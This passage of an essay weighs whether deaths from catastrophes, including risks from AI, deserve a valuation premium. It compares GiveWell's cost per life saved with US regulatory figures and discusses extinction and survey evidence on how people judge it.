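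The gap between rich and poor countries is far larger than any premium in the surveys, apart from the unreliable nuclear figure. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), a guide for donors, estimates that the best programmes save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, mainly by protecting children from malaria, vitamin A deficiency and infectious disease. An American transport rule can cost up to $14.2 million per death prevented and still pass its test, which is about 2,600 to 4,100 times as much. (That is the most the department would pay, and many rules cost much less.)

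Spending to prevent catastrophes looks better by this standard because it protects people everywhere. If Shulman and Thornley's proposed measures cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, at up to $80,000 per life. If they cut it by 0.5 percentage points, the cost would fall to at most $16,000 per life. Halving these costs to reflect a premium of 2 would not bring either below GiveWell's range.

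Some AI safety work may be cheaper than the measures as a whole, and a premium could affect whether donors fund it. If a donor could prevent deaths from AI for $8,000 each or deaths from malaria for $5,500 each, $100 million would prevent 12,500 deaths from AI or about 18,200 from malaria. With a premium of 2, the AI deaths would count as 25,000, so the donor would choose AI safety, and on average about 5,700 more people would die than if the money had gone to malaria.

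### Extinction and the people left behind

Some explanations of the premium assume that people will survive to react to the deaths. After a bombing, survivors grieve, lose trust in the police and demand punishment, and the punishment may deter other bombers. After human extinction, nobody would be left to do any of this. People can still fear extinction beforehand, but an agency should count that fear separately, as it would for any other threat.

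If the premium rested on reactions after the event, it would, oddly, be larger for a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people than for human extinction. The catastrophe would leave about 3 billion people who could be afraid and angry, whereas extinction would leave nobody.

If a company's recklessness kills everyone, the company has wronged them all, even though nobody is left to accuse it. The size of the premium depends on what the wrong consists of. If each death is a separate wrong, the premium per death is the same as for a single victim. If the only wrong is the reckless decision, its badness has to be divided among 8 billion deaths, and the premium per death is almost nothing.

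Many people also think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, though Chevalier doubts that government spending reflects even that sum. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert describes a study in which people compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most thought that going from no deaths to 80 percent was worse than going from 80 to 100 percent. According to Shulman and Thornley, only 23 percent judged extinction uniquely bad at first. This rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

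Judgments that shift so easily are a poor basis for a precise multiplier. The loss of humanity's future also seems to be what changed people's minds, and that loss would be just as great if an asteroid caused it.
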